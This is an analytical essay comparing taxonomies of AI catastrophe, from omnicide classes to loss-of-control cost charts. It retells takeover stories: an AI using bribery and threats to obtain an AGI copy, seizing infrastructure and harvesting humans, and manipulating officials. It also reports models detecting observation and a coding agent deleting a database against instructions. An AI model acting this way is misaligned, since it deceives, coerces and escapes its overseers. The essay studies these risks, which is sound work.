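Critch wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes how he has shifted his research towards AI safety. He announced at a press conference after the award that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*.

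Critch and Tsimerman wrote the paper for people who hear experts warn of extinction and ask, "But how?" They answer with stories, which they present as possibilities to avoid. They also hope that describing the dangers publicly will help create the popular support that large institutions often need before they can act. For this purpose, the stories have to be believable but not necessarily likely.

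The taxonomy first separates unintentional from intentional omnicide, then divides the intentional cases by who had the intent: states, institutions, individuals or AI systems.

In the story of unintentional omnicide, solar panels replace crops and people go hungry, though nobody wants humans to die. The story is similar to the Production Web.

A military that sets out to kill a large number of people would belong in the class for states. One of the short "Flash War" stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* shows how this could go further than planned. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each instructs its officers to answer any attack by annihilating the enemy. One country's system malfunctions and reports a false attack. The officers follow their instructions, and the war kills everyone.

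The class for institutions covers organisations such as corporations. An example would be a company that used autonomous weapons against people who stood in its way and then couldn't recall the weapons.

In the story about individuals, simulated atrocities become popular entertainment, and talk of destroying humanity spreads, partly as a joke. Some people come to seriously want this, whether to punish humanity for genocide or environmental damage, end human suffering, let AI make a fresh start, or feel the greatest possible power over others. Groups of them rehearse a worldwide attack with their AI systems in a simulated world until they have removed every point of failure. The real attack and the conflicts that follow kill most or all humans.

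In the more elaborate story about AI systems, companies start selling AGI in late 2026, but a strong taboo prevents it from affecting anyone who hasn't consented. It can act freely only inside special facilities, whose human employees carry out its instructions in the outside world. Narrow AI, which most people think has no goals, faces no such limits. A social media system has picked up a desire to survive from imitating humans. It uses a robot to bribe and frighten an employee of an AGI company into handing over a copy of the AGI. The two systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. Some humans side with them, and a world war kills a large part of the population. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule until the economy no longer needs them. The AI systems then harvest the whole biosphere, including humans, for fuel and building material.

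### The rule about transferred intent

Few people would want to kill everyone, and most wars and attacks have narrower targets. If only a wish to kill everyone counted as intent, the intentional classes would be almost empty, and a nuclear war that got out of hand would count as unintentional. Critch and Tsimerman avoid this by using the doctrine of transferred intent from homicide law. The UNC School of Government explains the doctrine with the example of a defendant who shoots at one person, misses and kills a bystander. The law treats the defendant as if the shot had killed the intended victim.

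An omnicide normally kills the intended victims along with everyone else. The Court of Appeals of Maryland dealt with a small version of this situation in *Henry v. State* and ruled that intent transfers to an unintended victim even when the intended victim has died.

According to *The Significance of Transferred Intent* (2013), lawyers acknowledge that the doctrine is a legal fiction and disagree about whether it gives just results. Some think the shooter is guilty at most of attempting to harm the intended victim. This dispute is about blame, but a taxonomy of disasters can have other aims, such as prevention. A general who plans to destroy one country with weapons that could destroy every country is dangerous because of the plan, and stopping the plan is the way to prevent the disaster. It therefore makes sense to group that case with other intended killings.

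But the rule also groups together people who would have to be stopped in different ways. The officers in the Flash War want their own country to survive. Better warning systems, a telephone line to the enemy or a peace treaty might stop them, but none of these would affect a group that wants humanity to end. The rule also doesn't settle how to classify every version of the Flash War. In one, each country has programmed its system to retaliate automatically, and the malfunction starts the war without a further human decision. The planners intended to kill their enemies only after a real attack, and there was none. The result could be called an intended killing or an accident, and Critch accepts in the 2021 post that flash wars could also be called accidents.

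### Whether the classes cover everything

The five classes are meant to be exhaustive. Every case is either intentional or unintentional, but the classes cover all the intentional cases only if every possible killer is a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. A loose network of terrorists may not be an institution, but its members are individuals, and the story about simulated worlds treats such groups that way. It is hard to think of a killer in an AI disaster that would fall outside all four classes.

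Overlap between the classes is a bigger problem. Each case goes in the first class on the list that fits, so a killing that a government and a company plan together counts under states, and an attack that terrorists carry out with a willing AI system counts under individuals.

This order can keep a catastrophe planned by an AI system out of the last class. Suppose a misaligned AI system feeds a general false intelligence in order to wipe out humanity, and the general launches a war that kills everyone. The general intended to kill, so the case goes in the class for states, even though the AI system planned it. Cases in which an AI system works by manipulating people will therefore rarely appear in the class for AI systems, and a count of the cases in each class could make humans look like the main danger.

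Critch and Tsimerman's AI story is hard to classify. They describe its class as involving no human intention to commit omnicide, but many humans in the story fight a world war, intending to kill each other in large numbers. If that war and the later harvest are parts of one event, the humans' intent counts under the transferred-intent rule, and the case moves to an earlier class. It stays in the class for AI systems only if the harvest is a separate event, in which AI systems kill whoever is left. The story can be read that way, since years might pass between the two. But the taxonomy has no rule for deciding where one event ends and the next begins, and a drawn-out catastrophe with several causes could be divided in many ways.

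It can also be hard to tell whether an AI system intended to kill at all. *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) covers a statement by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI. Selsam guesses that an unconstrained AI system built to solve very hard problems and manage huge engineering projects would industrialise until humans could no longer live on the planet. The ending is much like that of the Production Web, but the cause is a misaligned system rather than competition between companies.

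TASRA classifies the Production Web as Type 1, while a system from a single developer would be Type 3 or 4. In the omnicide taxonomy, both are unintentional if Selsam's system destroys the human habitat as a side effect. If it used humans as raw material, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, that would be intentional omnicide by AI. An observer might not be able to tell these two cases apart. Selsam also warns that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so tests reveal less and less about what they would do if free.

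TASRA has four types for harm that no unified group of creators intended and two for intended harm, while the omnicide taxonomy has one class for everything unintended and four for intended killing. The omnicide taxonomy therefore suits readers who want to know who would intend such killing. It is less helpful for readers worried mainly about accidents and economic competition, because it puts a laboratory mistake and the slow growth of an automated economy in the same class.

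### What the omnicide taxonomy leaves out

Critch and Tsimerman restrict the taxonomy to killing. If people stopped having children because AI companions were more appealing than human partners, humanity could disappear without anyone being killed, and the taxonomy would have no class for it. Two of their examples come close to this possibility. They mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which asks people to stop reproducing, as a group that has openly called for human extinction. In the AI story, many survivors of the war fall in love with AI systems meant to placate them, and humanity could have died out within a few generations because people stopped having children, even without the harvest.

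The taxonomy also excludes disempowerment without killing. The survivors in the AI story live comfortably, but they have no say in how the world is run and no way to regain it. If this is permanent, it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. The taxonomy includes it only if the AI systems start killing, or if the war has already killed almost everyone. The five classes can therefore cover every case of omnicide and still miss a large share of existential catastrophes.

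The paper offers no solutions either, concluding that each kind of omnicide warrants different preventive measures that are beyond its scope. Critch and Russell spent much of TASRA on such measures, so a reader can check whether their types are useful in practice. The omnicide taxonomy still has to be shown to be useful in this way. It seems plausible that terrorists and automated economies would need different measures, but less so that states and institutions would, since controls on autonomous weapons might work in much the same way on an army and a corporation.

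Critch and Tsimerman distinguish their paper from TASRA by remarking that TASRA does not explicitly consider omnicide. This is true of TASRA's six types. The tree starts from harm to society, none of its five questions is about how many people die, and a population made anxious by its email software counts as a case. But the remark is too strong for the paper as a whole. In the worst case of the Production Web, humanity perishes because it runs out of food and oxygen, and Critch and Russell's conclusion names human extinction among the risks. Critch and Tsimerman's own unintentional story ends in hunger, so the Production Web's ending should also count as omnicide, and the story would fit in their first class unchanged. The 2021 version of the Production Web was explicitly about human extinction, and Critch and Russell added the chance of a successful shutdown in TASRA.

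### Its use of AI 2027

The omnicide paper covers AI 2027 in one sentence, in a list of six related works. The other five are TASRA, the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the *International AI Safety Report*, an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about humans slowly losing influence to AI. Critch and Tsimerman do not retell any part of AI 2027, use its forecasts or assign its endings to their classes.

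Critch and Tsimerman wrote their own stories instead of using AI 2027. Their story about intentional omnicide by AI is the most similar to AI 2027. In both, AGI arrives within a few years and AI systems end up killing people they no longer need. In AI 2027 the danger develops inside a company that is automating its own research, whereas in Critch and Tsimerman's story it comes from a social media system that nobody had thought of as dangerous. The takeover in their story begins with a robot carrying a bag of cash.

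## Taxonomies based on cause, severity and causal pathway

Critch's two taxonomies sort disasters by who was responsible and what they intended. Other researchers sort risks by what goes wrong, how much harm it causes, or the steps that lead to that harm.

### Cause and severity as separate axes

Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety wrote a survey of AI risks as a chapter for an online textbook. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify each risk twice, once by cause and once by severity. They distinguish three causes, according to who or what is mainly responsible for the harm:

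- **Misuse:** people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The system may work exactly as its developers designed it.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted, even though its developers meant well.
- **Systemic risk:** harm emerges from the way AI fits into the economy, politics or the media. No single system has to behave badly. Examples are mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few hands.

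Severity also has three levels. Individual and local risks affect particular people or places, as when a self-driving car crashes or a regional power grid fails. Catastrophic risks affect about 10 percent of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, but humanity can recover. Existential risks, as in Bostrom's definition, rule out recovery.

Any cause can go with any level of severity. *Risk Decomposition*, another version of the same chapter, makes this explicit and gives existential risk from systemic failures as an example. The scheme does not imply that misuse causes only limited disasters or that only a misaligned superintelligence could end humanity.

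A risk in AI 2027 shows how the grid works. In July 2027, outside evaluators give Agent-3-mini, the cheaper model that OpenBrain is about to release, extra training on public data about biological weapons. The model then gives amateurs alarmingly effective instructions for designing one. In the scenario, the government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The cause is misuse, because the terrorists choose the goal and the model helps them reach it. The severity depends on how far the disease spreads. An outbreak in one city would be local, one that struck a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic, and one that left too few survivors to rebuild would be existential.

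The AI systems in the race ending also kill with biological weapons, but there the cause is misalignment. Although securing the model's weights might stop the terrorists, it would do nothing about an AI system that already runs the factories.

The boundaries between the levels of severity are vague. Grey and Segerie give the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as a historical example of a catastrophe. That was well under 10 percent of the world's population, so the pandemic meets their 10 percent threshold only if "affected" includes people who fell ill and recovered. *Risk Decomposition* sets a stricter threshold, a threat to the survival of at least 10 percent of the population. An attack that killed twenty million people on several continents would be too widespread to count as local but too small to count as catastrophic under the stricter threshold.

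The causes also overlap. Grey and Segerie expect most real disasters to combine several of them. For instance, someone might steal a misaligned system and use it for an attack, and the system might then pursue its own goals. They offer the categories as an aid to explanation.

### Why competition is not a category

Hendrycks and colleagues made the AI race one of their four categories, which is one reason why those categories overlap. Grey and Segerie treat competition as a "risk amplifier", something that makes harm from all three causes more likely and more severe:

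- It increases misuse because companies release powerful models before they have adequate security.
- It increases misalignment because developers have less time for safety research and testing.
- It increases systemic risk because businesses adopt AI before society has adapted. Algorithmic trading, for example, spread before stock exchanges had adequate mechanisms for halting a crash.

An attack with a hastily released model is classed as misuse, and competition helps explain how the attackers got the model. If competition were a fourth cause, the same attack would belong in two classes.

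There is also a practical reason to keep competition separate. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first to market, but they rarely cut back on safety testing, because regulators won't approve an untested drug and a company that sells a dangerous one faces enormous lawsuits. If similar rules for AI worked as well, they would reduce harm from all three causes even before anyone solved alignment.

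Grey and Segerie list four more amplifiers: accidents, corporate indifference, failures to cooperate, and the unpredictability of AI progress. TASRA classifies indifference as a separate type. Treating it as an amplifier makes sense if a company's product would have been harmful anyway and indifference only kept it on sale.

Accidents fit less well as amplifiers, because an accident can be the whole cause. While training a version of GPT-2, OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write text that was fluent and as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Nobody misused the model, and whether it was misaligned depends on which of Grey and Segerie's descriptions one uses. They first define misalignment broadly enough to include badly specified objectives, but when they contrast it with accidents, they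 describe it as AI systems knowingly acting against their developers' intent. On this narrower description, the GPT-2 case belongs to no risk category, and the accident has no other risk to amplify.

### The retelling of AI 2027

In an appendix, Grey and Segerie retell the Production Web and AI 2027 without placing either on the grid. Their retelling of the Production Web stops before the disaster, and they say the scenario could end in a sudden or a slow failure.

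They condense AI 2027 into six paragraphs. Several dates match the original, including the giant data centres of late 2025 and the superhuman coder of March 2027, but other details differ.

| | Original | Grey and Segerie's retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | February 2027 | 2026 |
| Speed of research in 2026 | Up to about twice normal | Months of progress in weeks |
| AI researchers in mid-2027 | The best humans still contribute | Each is far smarter than any human |
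| Who votes 6–4 | A committee of officials and company leaders | OpenBrain's leadership |
| Race ending | AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 | "Humanity's displacement", with no date |
| US–China relations after the slowdown | Talks fail, and AI systems later negotiate a treaty | The pause leads to unprecedented cooperation |

A reader who used the appendix to check the forecast would count the theft as a failed prediction if it had not happened by the end of 2026, although the original allowed two more months. The earlier date also leaves out China's decision to wait for a better model than Agent-1, which explains the original timing.

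The retelling shows corporate recklessness through a company that ignores its safety team, but it leaves out the weak public oversight in AI 2027. In the original, the race continues despite the leak to the press, subpoenas from Congress and the government's seats on the committee.

"Displacement" could mean that people die or that they only lose power. Either would be existential if permanent, so the severity is the same. But the retelling also omits the arms build-up, the robot factories and the treaty between the two misaligned systems. Without these steps, it is unclear how software in a data centre could displace anyone.

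The slowdown ending changes most in the retelling, where both superpowers recognise that losing control of AI is a greater threat than losing the race, and cooperate. The original by Kokotajlo and colleagues is much less reassuring. In December 2027, diplomats consider war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. They choose none of these, because neither government wants to seem to give in or trusts the other to be honest. The United States tightens its export controls instead. Two months later, Safer-3 gives the president the options of doing nothing, racing hard or making a deal, and the president chooses to race. The treaty comes only in July 2028.

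The retelling also leaves out the unelected committee that controls the AI systems at the end, which is surprising because Grey and Segerie list concentration of power among their systemic risks. By their definitions, the race ending is an existential catastrophe caused by misalignment, while the slowdown ending reduces that danger but creates a systemic risk.

Grey and Segerie's retelling gives each ending one paragraph of about the same length. In AI 2027 itself, the slowdown ending has fourteen dated chapters before 2030 and the race ending has four. Two of the retelling's six paragraphs cover 2025, as many as cover the two endings together. This version reasonably illustrates how competition can lead a company to keep using a system it has reason to distrust, but it is not a reliable summary of the forecast. The categories in the main text do not depend on the retelling.

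### Seven dimensions instead of one list

Grey and Segerie's list of three causes is one of many. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews earlier overviews and objects that their coverage and categories "seem to be fairly subjective". One overview divides the dangers into misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance. Another divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and TASRA uses six types of responsibility.

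Chin, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, responds by describing each risk along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did someone intend the harm? | Intentional, unintentional |
| Competency | Does the harm come from AI succeeding at something or failing at it? | Competent, incompetent |
| Entity | Who or what acts? | Humans, AI, both |
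| Polarity | Does the harm come from one agent or from several interacting? | Single-agent, multi-agent |
| Linearity | Does the cause lead straight to the harm, or through feedback loops and cascades? | Linear, non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those directly involved? | Internalized, externalized |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order, second-order or later |

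These values allow 3 × 2⁶ = 192 combinations. Chin examines six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. AI companies already test their models for capabilities related to the first three. Chin added the others because they have different combinations of values and more people now regard them as credible. Chin marks a risk "variable" on any dimension where it could take more than one value.

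Describing risks along seven dimensions lets Chin attach precautions to the values of each dimension. Checks on customers' identities help against any intentional harm, whether the customer wants a biological virus or a computer worm. Harm from several interacting agents calls for a map of how they interact. Someone who identifies a new risk can describe it along the same dimensions and immediately get a list of possible precautions.

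But assigning the values also takes judgement. Chin defines a harm as internalized if it falls mainly on people directly involved in the activity, yet rates both weapons of mass destruction and sudden loss of control as internalized. The example of sudden loss of control ends in human extinction, and most of the victims would have had nothing to do with the system. Chin also describes the order of gradual loss of control as variable in the discussion but lists it as first-order in the summary table.

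Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that others might be useful. But the seven dimensions make disagreements easier to locate. For example, a critic can change the reach of a biological attack from internalized to externalized without changing the other six values.

### From hazard to harm

Chin also models one possible pathway for each risk, as a flowchart from a hazard to an event to its consequences. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the biological example, it is an AI tool for designing biological agents, which could help medical researchers as well as terrorists. The pathway has these steps:

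1. A developer builds the tool and makes it available.
2. Someone with malicious intent uses it to help design a dangerous agent.
3. The attacker produces the agent.
4. The attacker releases it.
5. The disease spreads, injuring and killing large numbers of people.

Each step offers a chance to prevent or limit the disaster. The developer can restrict the tool's capabilities before releasing it, and governments can prepare to contain an outbreak. Calling the risk "misuse" identifies the attacker as the cause but does not show where anyone could intervene.

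Chin compares this pathway with the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and purify the spores. The worry is that AI could let people with much less specialised knowledge carry out a similar attack.

For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI system, the event is that it creates biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin takes these steps from a work of fiction, explaining that people who worry about this risk usually argue that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence and say little about the physical steps.

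The events resemble the race ending of AI 2027, which also has biological weapons and drones. In discussing them, Chin refers to the source only as "a fictitious scenario" and does not name AI 2027. Biological weapons and drones are common enough in takeover stories that the resemblance alone cannot identify the source. Chin uses the story as an illustration and takes no dates or probabilities from it. Most of Chin's precautions for this pathway would be taken before the superintelligence exists, such as halting development when AI systems come close to automating AI research to a dangerous degree.

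The historical comparison is the Chilean coup of 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent six months earlier, but it could do little once the armed forces turned against it. The coup shows that an established government can quickly lose control to a group that has planned in secret. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the plotters already had an army.

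The step from weapons to extinction is the least developed in Chin's model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into several steps. A hazardous process has to cause real damage, the damage has to spread widely, and attempts to stop it have to fail. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation, which becomes existential only if efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left also fail.

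Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence. Proof that AI could help start a pandemic would not show that everyone would die, because people live in many different places and circumstances, and some might survive and adapt. In AI 2027, the AI system sends drones after survivors in bunkers and on submarines. A terrorist group with the same virus would have no such drones. The extra steps help explain why the same weapon could cause a recoverable catastrophe in one scenario and extinction in another.

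Permanent disempowerment has a separate sequence, which need not include a disaster. People hand important decisions to AI systems, human influence declines, and eventually people have no realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone does not make the disempowerment permanent, since people may still be able to replace the systems. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely either sequence is.

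### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks for the MIT AI Risk Repository, which includes TASRA. They found that most of these risks fit into 24 subdomains, ranging from loss of privacy and fraud to misalignment and the centralisation of power. The repository also classifies risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

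Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the subdomain that fits it best, but the subdomains overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm, while "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. The risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon could belong in either.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

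For risks within their expertise, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

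| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These are averages across the experts. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five still did: the three at the top of the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5 percent.

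The numbers are not estimates of existential risk, because a disaster can meet the study's financial threshold and leave humanity's future intact, as Hurricane Katrina did by causing more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. That threshold is close to Grey and Segerie's 10 percent of humanity. The tournaments had different participants, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference, but a "catastrophic risk" in one study can be hundreds of times smaller than in another.

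Readers also cannot add the 24 estimates together to get an overall probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If all the experts were describing the same few disasters under different names, the chance could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated.

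The choice of categories affects the results, as competitive dynamics illustrates. Grey and Segerie treat competition as an amplifier of other risks, so they would not give it its own probability. In the Delphi study, it is a separate risk with a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Some of the disasters counted in that figure are presumably also counted in the figures for weapons and misalignment.

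The study also asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their field especially striking, or may care about harms that the severity scale does not capture well.

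Saeri and colleagues described each of the two scenarios in only one sentence because a more specific description, such as a share of national income spent on safety, might have anchored the experts on a number with no clear practical meaning. But with so little detail, experts who gave the same answer may have been imagining quite different policies.

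## The Loss of Control Playbook: AI 2027 as a data point

Grey and Segerie chose their categories first and added stories as illustrations. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report for policymakers that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, released in November 2025. They collected published scenarios in which people lose control of AI, estimated the cost of each in dollars, plotted the results on a chart and divided the chart into three classes. AI 2027's race ending is one of the twelve points on the chart.

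### Official definitions

Lawmakers had begun to use the term "loss of control" without agreeing on what it meant. A 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has one of the broadest definitions, covering any case where an AI system acts against its instructions or beyond the scope its designers intended. Some researchers use the term only for AI that is more intelligent than humans. Stix and colleagues looked for help in other industries and found the same confusion. In aviation the term can mean that a plane has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean that someone has lost a radioactive source.

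The European Union's code of practice defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition has practical consequences because the EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, describes one way to comply. The code was released on 10 July 2025 and is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

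Read literally, this definition covers incidents that have already happened. In 2025 an AI coding tool deleted a company's production database despite an explicit instruction not to change anything. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs when a journalist had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters had such cases in mind, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. The chapter supports their reading, since under one of its recitals companies in doubt should interpret the appendix containing the definition in light of the probability and severity of harm.

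The *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines loss of control more strictly. Under the definition in its first edition, in January 2025, AI systems had to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It was unclear whether this included cases in which people could regain control only with great difficulty and expense. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes them, describing the recovery of control as "either extremely costly or impossible". Charlotte Stix contributed to that edition, so its agreement with the Playbook on this point is not independent support.

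Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems evade or resist human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over more and more decisions, because they trust the systems or have to keep up with competitors, until nobody can oversee those decisions effectively. This can happen even if no AI system resists oversight. Bengio and colleagues restrict their main discussion to the active form and cover part of the passive form in a separate section on human autonomy.

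AI 2027's race ending combines active and passive loss of control. Agent-4's plot is active. The officials who come to depend on Agent-5's advice seem to be losing control passively, but Agent-5 is cultivating their dependence. Someone living through the story could easily mistake an active loss of control for a passive one.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems are able to undermine human control, they tend to use that ability, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so.

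### From 130 works to twelve scenarios

Since the definitions conflicted, Stix and colleagues turned to stories to find out what researchers mean by loss of control in practice. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, including AI 2027 and TASRA, and applied three filters:

1. **Is there a scenario?** A passage passed if it narrated in detail the events leading to an outcome, or gave a detailed logical argument for how AI could cause one. A five-premise argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that AI will probably lead to human extinction by 2100 passed in the second way.
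2. **Is it about loss of control?** The scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions: those in the EU code, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. Forty scenarios passed.
3. **Is the outcome concrete?** It had to be specific enough for an estimate of the economic damage, either from existing research on a similar disaster or from a rough calculation. Twelve scenarios passed.

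The second filter is as broad as the broadest of the four definitions. It had to be, because most of the works never use the phrase "loss of control". This limits what the exercise can show about the term, because many of the stories come from writers who were describing something else, such as power-seeking AI or economic competition.

The twelve scenarios come from eight works. TASRA and a 2025 blog post by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux supply three each. The score in the table is each scenario's position on the chart, from 0 to 100.

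| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios, including AI 2027) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| An AI system releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Humanity shuts down the Production Web, causing decades of disruption | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| A cybersecurity system locks people out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
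| An AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off a conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| AI systems that run power grids cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| TASRA's email assistant makes people anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| An AI system steals billions to bribe people into approving its code | $3 billion | 64 |

### The axes and the three degrees

The chart's two axes are severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a disaster affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes while it is falling. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage already done.

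They use economic cost to measure both. Disasters that hurt more people usually cost more, and so do blackouts, heatwaves and recessions that last longer. The costs range from billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, so the chart uses a logarithmic scale on which $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The denominator is about 14.740. For AI 2027, the logarithm of 543.5 trillion is about 14.735, which gives a score of 99.96. For the $3 billion theft, the logarithm is 9.477 and the score is 64.3. Extinction in AI 2027 therefore scores only about one and a half times as high as the theft, although its estimated cost is 180,000 times higher. The scores are useful for ranking scenarios but not for comparing how much harm they do.

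The chart has two boundaries, which divide it into three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause limited harm and are easy to contain, such as the deleted database. The $31 eggs would score 10.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult to contain, though people eventually manage it. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here.
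- **Strict loss of control** covers events of maximum severity that nobody can ever reverse, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

The lower boundary is about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. It comes from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how much damage makes an incident a national-level event. They set the threshold at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, which is about $1.4 billion after inflation. For earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, it was $100 million. Stix and colleagues adopted the highest figure. None of the twelve scenarios would change class with the lower figure, but a real incident might. If an AI system caused $500 million of damage to a power grid, the incident would be a Deviation on their chart, even though the agencies would have counted a cyberattack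 with the same effect as a national-level event.

The upper boundary is existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of it in the literature and placed the boundary for illustration only. They say none of their boundaries is exact.

### How AI 2027 became $543.5 trillion

The entry for AI 2027 quotes the race ending's description of the biological attack. The figure of $543.5 trillion is the average of two estimates. One is $600 trillion, from a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued a human life at $50,000. The other is $487 trillion, the world's total wealth, on the grounds that all of it would be lost if humans died out.

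At $50,000 a life, $600 trillion implies 12 billion deaths, but there are only about 8 billion people, which is also the number Stix and colleagues use for one of their pandemics. With 8 billion deaths, the first estimate would be $400 trillion and the average $443.5 trillion. Correcting the mistake would lower the score on the chart only from 100 to 99.4.

It matters more that both methods count only what exists today and leave out the future humanity would lose. The $120 trillion pandemic kills 25 to 35 percent of humanity. The Playbook estimates that extinction would cost four to five times as much, roughly in proportion to the number of deaths. Someone who cares about future generations would see a much larger difference, because humanity could recover from the pandemic.

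Almost nothing else about AI 2027 affects its entry. The theft of Agent-2, the committee's vote and the dates could all be different and the score would be the same. The other three extinction scenarios have identical scores and very different content:

- Dung's argument is mainly about permanent disempowerment. It counts as extinction because Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form.
- A report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is also about disempowerment and calls extinction "one salient route" to it.
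- TASRA's Production Web ends in extinction only in the worst case. The best case, a successful shutdown, is a separate scenario with a cost of $16.7 trillion.

A detailed forecast, two philosophical arguments and one branch of an illustrative story therefore count equally. This would be reasonable in a study of how bad the outcomes are, but it would be misleading to treat the four scenarios as four pieces of evidence that extinction is likely. Stix and colleagues explicitly decline to estimate how likely any scenario is.

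The Playbook covers only negative outcomes and charts each scenario by its final outcome, so it has no entry for the slowdown ending, which is good for most people. As a result, the chart omits the Chinese government's loss of control of its own AI system in that ending, even though this fits the EU code's definition.

The same rule makes it hard to see when control is lost in the race ending. Humans probably lose their last chance to keep control in December 2027, but an economist who measured the damage that month would find none. The damage appears only when the killing starts, and by then it is too late to act. Stix and colleagues recognise the general problem, warning that loss of control can creep up on people, so it may be hard to say when it happened.

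The Loss of Control Playbook also suggests that future research might classify extinction scenarios by the event that immediately precedes extinction. AI 2027 would then be grouped with engineered pandemics. Policymakers would learn more about the scenario from this classification, but still not how an AI system came to be in a position to use biological weapons.

### Problems with the dollar estimates

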